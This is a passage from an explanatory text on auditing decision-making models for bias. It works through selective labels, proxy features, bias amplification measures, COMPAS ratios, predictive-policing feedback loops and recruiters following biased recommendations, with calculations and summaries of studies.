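Selective labels can make unfair decisions look sound. Suppose the institution in the example is a lender that lends to everyone its assessors recorded as suitable, and "qualified" means able to repay. All 500 borrowers in A repay, and so do all 300 in B. The assessors appear to have made no mistakes in either group, because the 200 people they wrongly rejected have no repayment record. If the lender marks everyone it rejected as a defaulter, the labels again reflect its assessors' opinions, with 50 per cent of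 A and 30 per cent of B labelled as qualified.

An inspector should therefore count the missing outcomes in each group, here 500 in A and 700 in B, and find out whose decision caused them. Obtaining those outcomes means sometimes taking an action that looks worse in order to learn from it, which Chouldechova and Roth call the need to explore. If the lender approved 50 randomly chosen people from each rejected group, about 14 in B and none in A would be expected to repay. That would expose the assessors' error, but it would also produce about 86 defaults, which hurt the borrowers as well as the lender. Chouldechova and Roth ask whether one group would bear more of this harm than another. In medicine or criminal justice, the harm could be much more serious.

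### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Deleting the column that shows each person's group leaves proxies in place, such as the distance between home and work in the Evolv case. Suppose the applicants in the example live in two districts, North and South. Of the 1,000 people in group A, 800 live in North, and of the 1,000 in group B, 800 live in South. In each district, half of each group is qualified, and the assessors' errors in group B are spread evenly between the districts.

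The model no longer has the group column, but it has each applicant's district and a perfect test of qualifications. North has 500 qualified people, 400 from A and 100 from B. The assessors recorded all 400 from A and 60 of the 100 from B as suitable, a total of 460, or 92 per cent. South also has 500 qualified people, but 400 of them are from B, and the assessors recorded only 340 of the 500 as suitable, or 68 per cent. The model therefore gives a qualified person in North a score of 0.92 and an equally qualified person in South a score of 0.68. If there are 500 places, they all go to people in North, 400 from A and 100 from B.

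If the institution also deletes the district, every qualified person scores 0.80 and the penalty disappears, even though the labels are as wrong as before. The harm in this example requires both wrong labels and a feature that reveals who received them, which helps explain why Ceccon and colleagues found the combination so damaging. Real data is rarely this simple, because the features that measure qualifications often reveal the group too.

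An inspector can measure how much the features reveal by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from them. Ceccon and colleagues summarise the result with a standard measure called the AUC. In this case, the AUC is the chance that the second model ranks a random member of B as more likely to belong to B than a random member of A, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the features identify the group perfectly. In the example, district alone gives 0.80.

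Testing all the features together matters because people may not recognise a proxy. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) used four vital signs from American intensive care patients to predict recorded race or ethnicity. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, and still reached an AUC of 0.74. Much of the information came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen through the skin. Its readings vary with skin colour, and they gave an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for oxygen readings taken directly from an artery. Hospitals could not simply remove blood oxygen from an intensive care model, because it is essential to assessing these patients.

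Some other features are easier to leave out. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that an extra feature can improve predictions of a faulty label while worsening predictions of the real outcome. They imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will therefore rank the wrong person as the greater risk.

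They also tested the idea on the synthetic version of the patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They compared two models that predicted cost, one using 150 features, including past spending and demographic details, and the other using only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, however many places were available. But the rule for leaving out a feature depends on how it relates to the real outcome, which usually hasn't been recorded.

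Deleting the protected attribute can also do harm. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compared two versions of a medical risk score in a setting where family history records were less complete for Black participants. The version without race underestimated their risk. Black participants made up 66.1 per cent of the half it ranked as higher risk, compared with 74.4 per cent when the score included race. The fault was in a feature, family history, and including race helped the model account for it. When the fault is in the labels, as with groups A and B, including the protected attribute helps the model reproduce the error. In both cases, the institution should keep the attribute for testing.

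### Evidence from outside the records

Inspecting the records can show who made the labels, how often each group received a favourable one, how many outcomes are missing, and how strongly the features reveal group membership. It cannot show that 200 of the 700 people in B whom the assessors rejected were qualified, because that requires evidence that did not come from the assessors.

One source is blind re-assessment. The institution draws 100 rejected files at random from each group, removes names, districts and the original decisions, mixes in some accepted files, and gives them all to new assessors. Accurate assessors should find about 29 qualified people among B's rejected files and none among A's. If the original assessors had been right that only 300 people in B were qualified, the new ones would find none in either group. Real assessors make mistakes, so comparing the groups is more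 informative than either number alone.

A related method changes only one detail in a file. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, suggest showing health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with a particular ethnic group. They warn that few aspects of a person are as easy to change as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. The experiments also measure how people decide now, which may differ from how their predecessors decided when they made the labels.

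The other main source is an independently measured outcome. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, requires that a measure of need not depend on the training label or the features used to construct it, that a clinician be able to defend it as a measure of need, and that it come from outside the data that feeds the model. The number of diagnosed conditions in the Obermeyer study only partly meets these criteria, since a diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor. Blood tests come closer to meeting them, though someone still has to order the tests.

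When collecting the real outcome for everyone would cost too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting it for a small group and using that group to check which features help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 3 per cent of the available data, covering 1,024 patients, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible labels. An institution can use a small sample like this to choose between labels it already holds, but not to obtain one that nobody has measured.

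Even good outside evidence may not reveal historical bias. If a gap in science grades came from unequal schooling, blind assessors and an independent exam would both confirm the gap. Chouldechova and Roth observe that to correct data, one must either know how the measurement went wrong or judge what the data would look like in an unbiased world. Re-assessment and independent outcomes can help show how the measurement went wrong, but the institution has to make and defend the judgment about an unbiased world itself.

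## Testing whether a model exaggerates the pattern

A model can treat two groups more differently than its training labels do, even when the labels are accurate. Researchers call this *bias amplification*, and it can happen simply because the model is built to be as accurate as possible. Suppose an institution's records label 600 of the 1,000 applicants in group A as suitable, and 400 of the 1,000 in group B. The model's only input is each applicant's group, and its output must be yes or no. The most accurate rule is to say yes to everyone in A and no to everyone in B, which is correct for 600 people in each group, or 60 per cent. The gap between the groups is then 100 percentage points in the model's decisions, compared with 20 in the records.

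The model could instead answer at random in the recorded proportions, with a yes for 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B. The gap would stay at 20 points. In group A, the model's answer and the recorded answer would both be yes 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both be no 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), which makes 52 per cent accuracy. The figure for group B is the same. This is 8 points less accurate than the rule with the 100-point gap, so a developer who cares only about accuracy will choose that rule.

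The jump comes from the threshold. A model that gives everyone in A a score of 0.6 and everyone in B a score of 0.4 matches the records exactly, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts all of A and rejects all of B. A threshold of 0.3 would accept everyone and one of 0.7 would accept nobody, so either would close the gap. Comparing average scores will miss these effects, so the test has to compare decisions at the threshold the institution plans to use.

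Real models have other features to go on, which reduces the effect without removing it. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how far the most accurate rule overshoots when the features follow normal distributions (bell curves). They measure how informative the features are by a distance *D*. For a single test score, *D* is the number of standard deviations between the average suitable applicant and the average unsuitable one. If a share *p* of a group is suitable, the rule selects a share

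1 − (1 − *p*) Φ(*β* + *D*/2) − *p* Φ(*β* − *D*/2),

where *β* = −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*D*, and Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. Applying the formula to each group in turn, with *p* at 0.6 and 0.4, gives these results:

| Distance *D* | Selected in A | Selected in B | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 60% |
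| 0.5 | 79.8% | 20.2% | 60 points | 63% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 35 points | 71% |
| 2 | 61.6% | 38.4% | 23 points | 85% |

Leino and colleagues call this overshoot unavoidable, because any change that removes it makes the predictions less accurate. But accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels, which may be wrong.

### Putting a number on it

The simplest measure of amplification is the gap in the predictions minus the gap in the labels. In the opening example, it is 80 points. Zero means the model kept the gap as it was, and a negative number means it narrowed the gap. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and shows that it splits into two kinds of error: false positives, which raise a group's selection rate, and false negatives, which lower it. Amplification equals the favoured group's false positive share minus the other group's, plus the other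 group's false negative share minus the favoured group's, with each share taken out of everyone in the group. In the example, 40 per cent of A are false positives and 40 per cent of B are false negatives, which adds up to 80 points. Testers can use the split to see whether the model is wrongly selecting people in one group or wrongly rejecting people in the other.

The calculation needs only each group's selection rate in the labels and in the predictions. With those four numbers from the 1979 trial, St George's could have found out whether its program disadvantaged women and minorities more than the panel did.

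In 2017, Zhao and colleagues published a well-known early result from a model that labelled photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Leino and colleagues report that the person cooking was twice as likely to be a woman as a man in the data, and five times as likely in the model's predictions. Women's share of the cooks therefore rose from about 67 to 83 per cent.

That result can combine two different mistakes, because the model was predicting both the activity and the person's sex. It might label a man as a woman because he is cooking, or fail to recognise the cooking because the cook is a man. In 2021 the computer scientists Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky proposed a *directional* measure that separates the two. One version measures only how the group affects the predicted task, and the other measures only how the task affects the predicted group. Hiring and lending systems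 usually predict an outcome for people whose group is fixed, so the first version is the appropriate one for them.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) sets out the group-to-task formula. For each pairing of a group with an outcome, the tester takes the share of the group given that outcome in the predictions and subtracts the share given it in the labels. The tester keeps the sign of this difference if the labels pair that group and outcome more often than chance would, and reverses it otherwise. The measure is the average over all the pairings. In the opening example, each of the four pairings (A suitable, A unsuitable, B suitable and B unsuitable) contributes 40 points, so the average is 40, while the change in the gap was 80. With two groups and two outcomes, the directional figure is always half the change in the gap, so readers comparing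 published results have to check which measure each one uses.

Hall and colleagues point out that a score of zero does not show that a model is fair, because a model that merely reproduces the recorded gap also scores zero.

### Why models overshoot

Much of the evidence on causes comes from artificial groups, because researchers can then set the amount of bias themselves. Hall and colleagues took standard collections of small pictures, such as clothes, animals and vehicles, randomly divided the categories into positive and negative, and trained models to tell the two apart. They created two groups by inverting the colours of some pictures and leaving the rest unchanged. They inverted more of the negative pictures than the positive ones, and varied the gap to control how well the group predicted the label. The models added no bias when the group carried no information about the label, but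 consistently amplified the difference when the group was a useful but imperfect clue.

The models seem to have amplified the pattern mainly because the group was easier to recognise than the category. A model built only to spot inverted colours was right every time on the clothes and 96 per cent of the time on a harder set of photographs. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the models relied on this easy clue, and declined as they learned to recognise the categories. The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the models had to predict the inversion while the picture's content defined the group. Early training then narrowed the gap instead of widening it. In another experiment, they blended two pictures, one showing the category and one showing the group, and varied how visible each was. Amplification appeared only when the group was clearly more visible than the category.

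A hiring model may be in a similar position if it can infer someone's sex from a CV more reliably than it can judge competence. A tester can check this by training a second model to predict the protected attribute, as Ceccon and colleagues did, and comparing its performance with the main model's. Hall and colleagues note that developers may be reluctant to build such a model because it predicts sensitive information.

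Hall and colleagues varied the number of layers in a model from 8 to 110, as well as their width, and found the least amplification at intermediate sizes. Their explanation is that a small model can use only the easiest clues, while a large one can use the group as well as the category, which makes it more confident. They found only a weak link between amplification and overconfidence, which means being right less often than the model's stated confidence implies. They also varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's fitted numbers small. The penalty that gave the least amplification was almost three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer may have to choose between lower amplification and higher accuracy. All these experiments used pictures, with two groups and two labels, so the same settings may not suit a model of loan applicants.

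Some amplification does not improve accuracy. Leino and colleagues generated data in which the two classes were equally common, so the best rule would have predicted each half the time. They included one strong feature for each class and 1,000 weak features that all favoured one class. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to produce a probability. It predicted the favoured class about 24 percentage points too often, because gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of fitting, gave the weak features too much weight for the amount of data available. In related experiments, the excess shrank as the training set grew.

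The problem also occurred in a model that predicted from celebrity photographs whether people had labelled a face attractive. Removing the weak features cut the excess from 7.7 points to 0.2, and accuracy rose from 79.6 to 79.9 per cent. The excess here is the difference between a class's predicted and recorded shares, calculated without dividing people into groups. Calculating it separately for each group and subtracting one result from the other gives the amplification defined above.

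A model can also serve a small group poorly because training reduces the total error, and that group contributes little to it. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues proved in *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) that when one group dominates, the final model lies very close to the model that would fit the majority alone. Training can reach that majority model first and then take a long time to reach the final one, because the remaining corrections are tiny. In a test on American census data, high-income women made up 3 per cent of the training set. Reaching 90 per cent accuracy on these women took 416 per cent more training than reaching 90 per cent overall, or about five times as much. In a test on satellite images, where bluish images made up about 3 per cent, the minority took 45 per cent more training.

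These results measure delays in accuracy, not gaps in selection. Even so, a team that stops training when overall accuracy looks good may stop before the model has learned to recognise women with high incomes. Training for longer does not fully solve the problem, since amplification rose slightly again near the end of training in the experiments by Hall and colleagues.

Mathematical work supports the idea that both size and regularisation matter. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) studied ridge regression, a simple method with a built-in regularisation penalty. They found that there may be a best penalty or a best time to stop training, and that adding parameters does not remove every difference in error between groups. However, they define amplification differently, as the gap in error between the groups under one shared model divided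 by the gap when each group has its own model. The rule that accepts all of A and none of B is wrong about 40 per cent of the people in each group, so comparing error rates would not reveal a problem.

### Marking the work of English learners

Wang and colleagues looked for amplification in the automatic marking of California's science test for eighth-grade pupils, who are about 13 or 14. Human markers had given each short answer 0, 1 or 2. Pupils still learning English wrote about 14 per cent of the answers, and on a typical question only 3.76 per cent of their answers got full marks.

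The researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each and set aside 30 per cent of the answers for checking and testing. To imitate the much smaller datasets that most questions have, they trained on only 1 per cent of the rest, or about 1,400 answers per question, of which roughly 200 came from English learners. They trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, ten times on each question from different random starting points. On all five questions, the gap in full marks between English learners and other pupils was wider in the model's marks than in the human marks. The increase was between 0.7 and 1.6 points, or 3.4 to 9.0 per cent of the original gap.

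The effect is small but consistent, and the researchers attribute it to the shortage of high-scoring answers by English learners. Their results only partly support that explanation. Adding 20 real answers of this kind to the training data clearly reduced amplification on three questions, hardly changed it on one and slightly increased it on another. The experiment also treats the human marks as correct. If the markers undervalued good science written in imperfect English, the baseline includes that unfairness, which may be much larger than the 1 or 2 points added by the model.

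### The COMPAS figure of 20.58 per cent

A much larger figure comes from data on COMPAS, a commercial program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) trained a logistic regression on COMPAS records published by the news organisation ProPublica, counting scores of 6 to 10 as high risk. The impact ratio, here the share of other defendants rated high risk divided by the share of Black defendants rated high risk, was 0.4821 in the records and 0.3755 in the model's predictions. The article describes the division the other way round, but it also reports that Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely to be rated high risk in the records, which agrees with the definition used here.

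Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that the model amplified the racial disparity by 20.58 per cent. The calculation is correct, but it is one of several ways to describe the same change:

| What changed | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ratio, in points | 0.4821 − 0.3755 | 10.66 points lower |
| The ratio, as a proportion | 0.1066 ÷ 0.4821 | 22.1% lower |
| The shortfall from an equal ratio of 1 | (0.6245 − 0.5179) ÷ 0.5179 | 20.58% higher |
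| Black defendants' relative chance of a high-risk rating | 2.66 ÷ 2.07 | about 28% higher |

The reported figure is therefore how much the shortfall from equality grew. Calculating it from the rounded figures of 48 and 37 per cent gives 21.2 per cent instead.

None of these numbers measures amplification as a change in the gap, and the ratios alone are not enough to calculate it. Suppose that 50 per cent of Black defendants and 24.1 per cent of other defendants were high risk in the records, a gap of 25.9 points. If the model rated 50 per cent of Black defendants and 18.8 per cent of the others high risk, the gap would grow to 31.2 points. If it rated only 30 per cent and 11.3 per cent high risk, the ratio would be just as low, but the gap would shrink to 18.7 points. Both outcomes fit the published ratios. A tester should therefore report the selection rates, so that readers can calculate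 either the gap or the ratio.

The choice of label is a bigger problem. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai define high risk by the COMPAS score, so their labels appear to be the program's own outputs, not later arrests. If so, the experiment shows that a regression trained to imitate COMPAS exaggerated the disparity in COMPAS's ratings, and this is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The article argues that COMPAS itself probably exaggerated the disparity in the records used to build it by at least as much, but the experiment does not show this. Showing it would require a comparison with those records.

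An earlier study by one of the two researchers avoids this problem. It used American mortgage applications from 2019, with the lenders' actual decisions as labels, and found that a model's predictions disadvantaged Black applicants more than the lenders' decisions had.

### Choosing the right baseline for generated images

Image generators have no threshold, but their settings can have a similar effect. They are usually diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, changed the settings for this process without changing the trained model. In one training set of handwritten digits, 90 per cent had a background colour matched to the digit. The model's pictures had matching colours less often than the training data when it used few steps, and more often when it used many. In other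 tests, bias also grew with the *guidance scale*, a setting that controls how closely the picture follows the request. The same trained model can therefore reduce or amplify bias depending on its settings, so a test result means little unless the tester records them.

Roos and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" and had another model judge the sex of the person shown. The share of men ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent depending on the number of steps used to generate each picture, so the share of women ranged from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. Picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising, so a user could avoid some of the imbalance with little loss of quality. The researchers do not call this amplification, because they did not establish how many of the lawyers in the training pictures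 were men.

The wrong baseline can make a model appear to amplify bias more than it does. Some studies compare generated pictures with employment statistics. This shows whether the pictures misrepresent the workforce, but the training data may have misrepresented it just as badly. Even a comparison with the training pictures can mislead. Seshadri and colleagues, whose study Roos and colleagues summarise, compared the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures with their share in its training data. Much of the apparent amplification came from a mismatch between the detailed captions used in training and the short, gender-neutral prompts used in the test. Some amplification remained after they allowed for the mismatch.

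Suppose 30 per cent of the lawyers in the training pictures are women, but most of the women's captions say "female lawyer" or give a woman's name. Among the pictures whose captions say only "lawyer", 10 per cent show women. If a generator produces 10 per cent women for the prompt "lawyer", it has reproduced its training data, but a tester who compares its output with the overall figure will report that the share of women fell by 20 percentage points.

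A tester can rule this out by comparing generated pictures with training pictures that have similar captions. One way is to calculate the baseline only from training pictures whose captions resemble the test prompts in length and detail and do not mention sex. Another is to use real training captions as prompts and compare each set of generated pictures with the pictures that originally carried those captions. If the gap between the sexes is still wider in the generated pictures, wording is unlikely to be the reason. Both methods require access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. When testing a model that makes decisions about people, the tester should likewise compare labels and predictions for the same applicants, using only applicants kept out of training. Otherwise a change in who applied can look like a fault in the model.

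Large language models are harder to test because developers train them in several stages, each with different data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that any stage could amplify, preserve or reduce a bias, and that researchers have not yet traced the effect through the whole process. They add that, for image generators, matching the share of women in the training data to the share wanted in the output is not enough, and that no known training method reliably produces the intended share. A developer who has saved copies of a model from each stage can at least run the same prompts on all of them and see where the gap widens.

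## Checking whether outputs become the next training data

Comparing a model with its training labels covers only one round of training. Once an institution uses the model, the model's outputs can shape the records used to train the next version, creating a *feedback loop*. An auditor can draw the loop in four steps: the system produces an output, somebody acts on it, the action leaves a record, and developers retrain the system on those records.

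| System | Output | Action | Record | What nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prediction | Areas ranked by risk | Police patrol the top areas | Crimes that officers find | Crimes in areas without patrols |
| Hiring | Recommended candidates | Recruiters choose whom to interview | Recruiters' decisions | Whom they would have chosen unaided |
| Text generation | Articles and posts | People publish them | Web pages | What people would have written themselves |

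At the record step, the auditor should ask whether the same record would exist if the output had been different. If not, the system partly determines what its developers observe, and the auditor should mark that point on the drawing. A crime forecast affects whether a record exists at all, as a lender's decision does in the selective labels problem. A hiring recommendation affects what the record contains, because a recruiter who follows it records the system's recommendation as a human decision. St George's never refitted its program, so the program's outputs never became its training data.

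### Patrols that follow past discoveries

Police in Los Angeles and other American cities adopted PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks, so each recorded incident temporarily raises the expected crime rate nearby. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this kind of system to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls.

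Each ball in the urn stands for a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The other area gains no ball that day, however much crime took place there. The model makes the generous assumption that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. The aim is for an area with 60 per cent of the crime to get 60 per cent of the patrols.

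Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 records in A and 40 in B. A model divides 100 patrols a month in proportion to these records, and each patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime. In the first month, on average, the 60 patrols in A find 6 crimes and the 40 in B find 4. The records rise to 66 and 44, so A still has 60 per cent of them and the next month's patrols are split the same way. The forecast has only reproduced the old records, but it looks accurate because 60 per cent of new discoveries come from A. The number of crimes found per patrol would show that the areas are alike, at one in ten in both, but the model uses only the counts.

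In the one-officer version, chance also affects the outcome. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, whose shape here depends only on the starting counts. With starting counts of 60 and 40, A's long-run share averages 60 per cent, and 19 times in 20 it falls between about 50 and 69 per cent. With starting counts of one each, every split is equally likely. So when crime rates are equal, the loop preserves the old gap on average.

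Unequal crime rates lead to a different result. Suppose each area starts with 50 records, and a patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 20 per cent in B. B should then get two-thirds of the patrols.

| Month | Patrols in A and B | Crimes found in A and B | Records afterwards | B's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 5 and 10 | 55 and 60 | 52.2% |
| 2 | 47.8 and 52.2 | 4.8 and 10.4 | 59.8 and 70.4 | 54.1% |
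| 3 | 45.9 and 54.1 | 4.6 and 10.8 | 64.4 and 81.3 | 55.8% |

At first the loop helps, because B's share moves towards the correct 66.7 per cent. It passes that figure in month 14 and keeps rising, since B gets more patrols and each of them finds more crime. After about 20 years it reaches 90 per cent. Ensign and colleagues proved that the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol, however small the difference, and gave the example of crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent.

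However, the proof puts no limit on how long this takes. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent and the same starting records, the average path would take about 13 billion years to give B 90 per cent of the patrols. Deleting old records speeds this up greatly because each new discovery then counts for more, and PredPol uses a limited window of past data. Ensign and colleagues also deleted old records when they simulated two areas of Oakland, California, which started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Estimates of drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7 per cent of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days the urn model was sending it every patrol. The simulation does not show what Oakland's police did.

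### The correction, and why reports only help

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discoveries in proportion to how often the police visit an area. In the example with equal crime, A gets 60 per cent of patrols, so the department drops 60 per cent of A's 6 discoveries and keeps 2.4. It drops 40 per cent of B's 4 discoveries and also keeps 2.4. Adding equal amounts gradually moves the records towards an even split. When B has twice as much crime as A, its additions are twice as large as A's, and its share of the records settles at two-thirds.

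A department can apply this filter without seeing inside the software. In simulations with PredPol itself, the filtered predictions fluctuated around the correct split, though with a lot of noise. The filter discards more than half the discoveries in the example, which could be avoided by instead giving each record less weight as patrols increase. Neither method can correct records made by officers who watch some residents more closely than others, because both assume that officers find crime at its true rate.

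Residents also report crimes themselves. Reports arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes, so they keep adding balls in the right proportion. If crime rates are equal, this is enough to bring the patrols to an even split eventually. If they are unequal, the discoveries still pull patrols towards the area with more crime. Let *a* be the true share of crime in A, the area with less crime, and let *κ* be the total weight of reports divided by the weighted difference between the two discovery rates. A's long-run share of patrols is then

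(1 + *κ*)/2 − √[((1 + *κ*)/2)² − *aκ*].

With rates of 10 and 20 per cent, and equal weight on reports and discoveries, *a* is 1/3 and *κ* is (0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1), or 3. A gets 26.8 per cent of patrols instead of the 33.3 per cent it should get. Including reports helps a lot, but the method requires residents everywhere to report crime equally readily. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, systems that used only victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police.

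### Whether such loops always run away

Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, wrote that hiring tools such as Amazon's create runaway feedback loops, and that researchers had shown the same for predictive policing. The Amazon example is weak evidence because Dastin's account does not describe the tool's recommendations becoming training data. The policing example was an earlier simulation of Oakland by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which also supplied the data for the urn model.

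Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with real crime records from Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that maps where past crimes cluster, in one version using a month of records and another using a year. The simulation covered 300 days from January 2019, and they ran it 20 times in each of eight settings. The settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes (all types or only aggravated assault), and whether the system also received reports, which covered 40 per cent of crimes. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a crime there.

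Policing became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight settings under PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in only three with the one-year map. The gap between Black and White neighbourhoods was less predictable. Measured as police relative to crime, it widened in six settings under PredPol, in four with the one-month map and in six with the one-year map. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used assault records, but mostly towards White ones when it used records of all crimes.

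Semsar and colleagues found that a racial gap narrowed when patrols were moving towards the group that had fewer police at the start. In a longer simulation, such a gap might have closed and then widened in the other direction. Changes in reported crime could also redirect patrols, causing amplification to subside and later resume. The Baltimore simulation undermines the claim that bias will steadily grow in any system with a feedback loop. It doesn't contradict the proof by Ensign and colleagues, because that proof assumes constant crime rates and unlimited time.

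An auditor needs to look at the level of inequality as well as its trend. PredPol had the most equal policing between neighbourhoods, on average, in six of the eight settings, even though its inequality was growing in all eight. The simulation treats recorded crime as all crime, uses one reporting rate for the whole city and leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols, so its percentages are not forecasts for Baltimore.

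There is less evidence from actual use. Semsar and colleagues summarise a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when analysts chose the hot spots and days when an algorithm did. George Mohler, one of the trial's researchers, had introduced the model behind PredPol. The trial did not examine where patrols concentrated after long use, so it does not settle whether a feedback loop develops.

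### People who follow a biased recommendation

A feedback loop can also pass through a human decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how recommendations affect decisions, using 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers matched the qualified résumés for quality and signalled race through names and membership of student or ethnic associations.

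Participants made the first choice unaided and the next three with recommendations from a simulated AI, which left 1,526 usable decisions. The moderate bias copied the preferences of three real language models, while the severe bias recommended only one racial group. For high-paid jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | Chance of choosing mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% |
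| Favour only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% |
| Favour only the other group | 9% |

The moderately biased AI favoured White candidates 74 per cent of the time, and people copied it almost exactly. Even those who said the recommendations were poor often followed them. But the candidates were designed to be equally good, so participants never had to choose a weaker candidate to follow the AI. A recruiter who could see a real difference in quality might resist more.

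*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which European Commission researchers recruited more realistic participants, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had members of the public do sums or play a game in which they could repay a loan, then trained models to predict how well they did. A "generic" model used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while a "fair" model left both out. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either unaided or with one of the models, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

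Participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

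This is a serious problem for the Montreal Declaration's demand (clause 9.2) that a person make a free and informed final decision, because the professionals had been warned and had the power to refuse. Human control is still worth having, since it leaves somebody answerable for the result. But an institution that relies on it as a safeguard against discrimination should show that its reviewers reject biased recommendations. It can make their judgment more independent by having them record their own decision before they see the system's.

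Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that biased decisions then enter the training data for the next model and the bias compounds. Neither hiring experiment tested that step, since nobody retrained a model on the participants' choices. The figures from Wilson and colleagues suggest that people mostly pass on a moderate bias (74 per cent became 75) and slightly reduce an extreme one (100 became 90). Any growth in bias from round to round would therefore have to come mainly from the model, for example through its threshold.

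### Generated text and pictures

Language models learn largely from the web, which now contains a great deal of their own output. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for errors in the AI detectors they used. They estimate that 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the previous two years. The study used real web pages to measure how much generated text future models may be trained on, but it did not measure how that text affects their biases.

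People usually expect training on model outputs to cause harm because generators produce common patterns too often and rare ones too seldom. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model trained on such text can learn exaggerated versions of the first model's stereotypes, and that further rounds of training compound the effect.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this on a small language model with half a billion parameters. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 occupations. Then, in each of five rounds, they had it write new biographies and trained it on those. After each round the model had to identify the occupation in real biographies it had not seen, choosing between two options such as nurse and physician. The researchers measured the difference between its success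 rates for men and women in each occupation and combined the differences into one figure, in percentage points.

| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from the opening words of real biographies | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Generated after reading three real examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
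| Human-written only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

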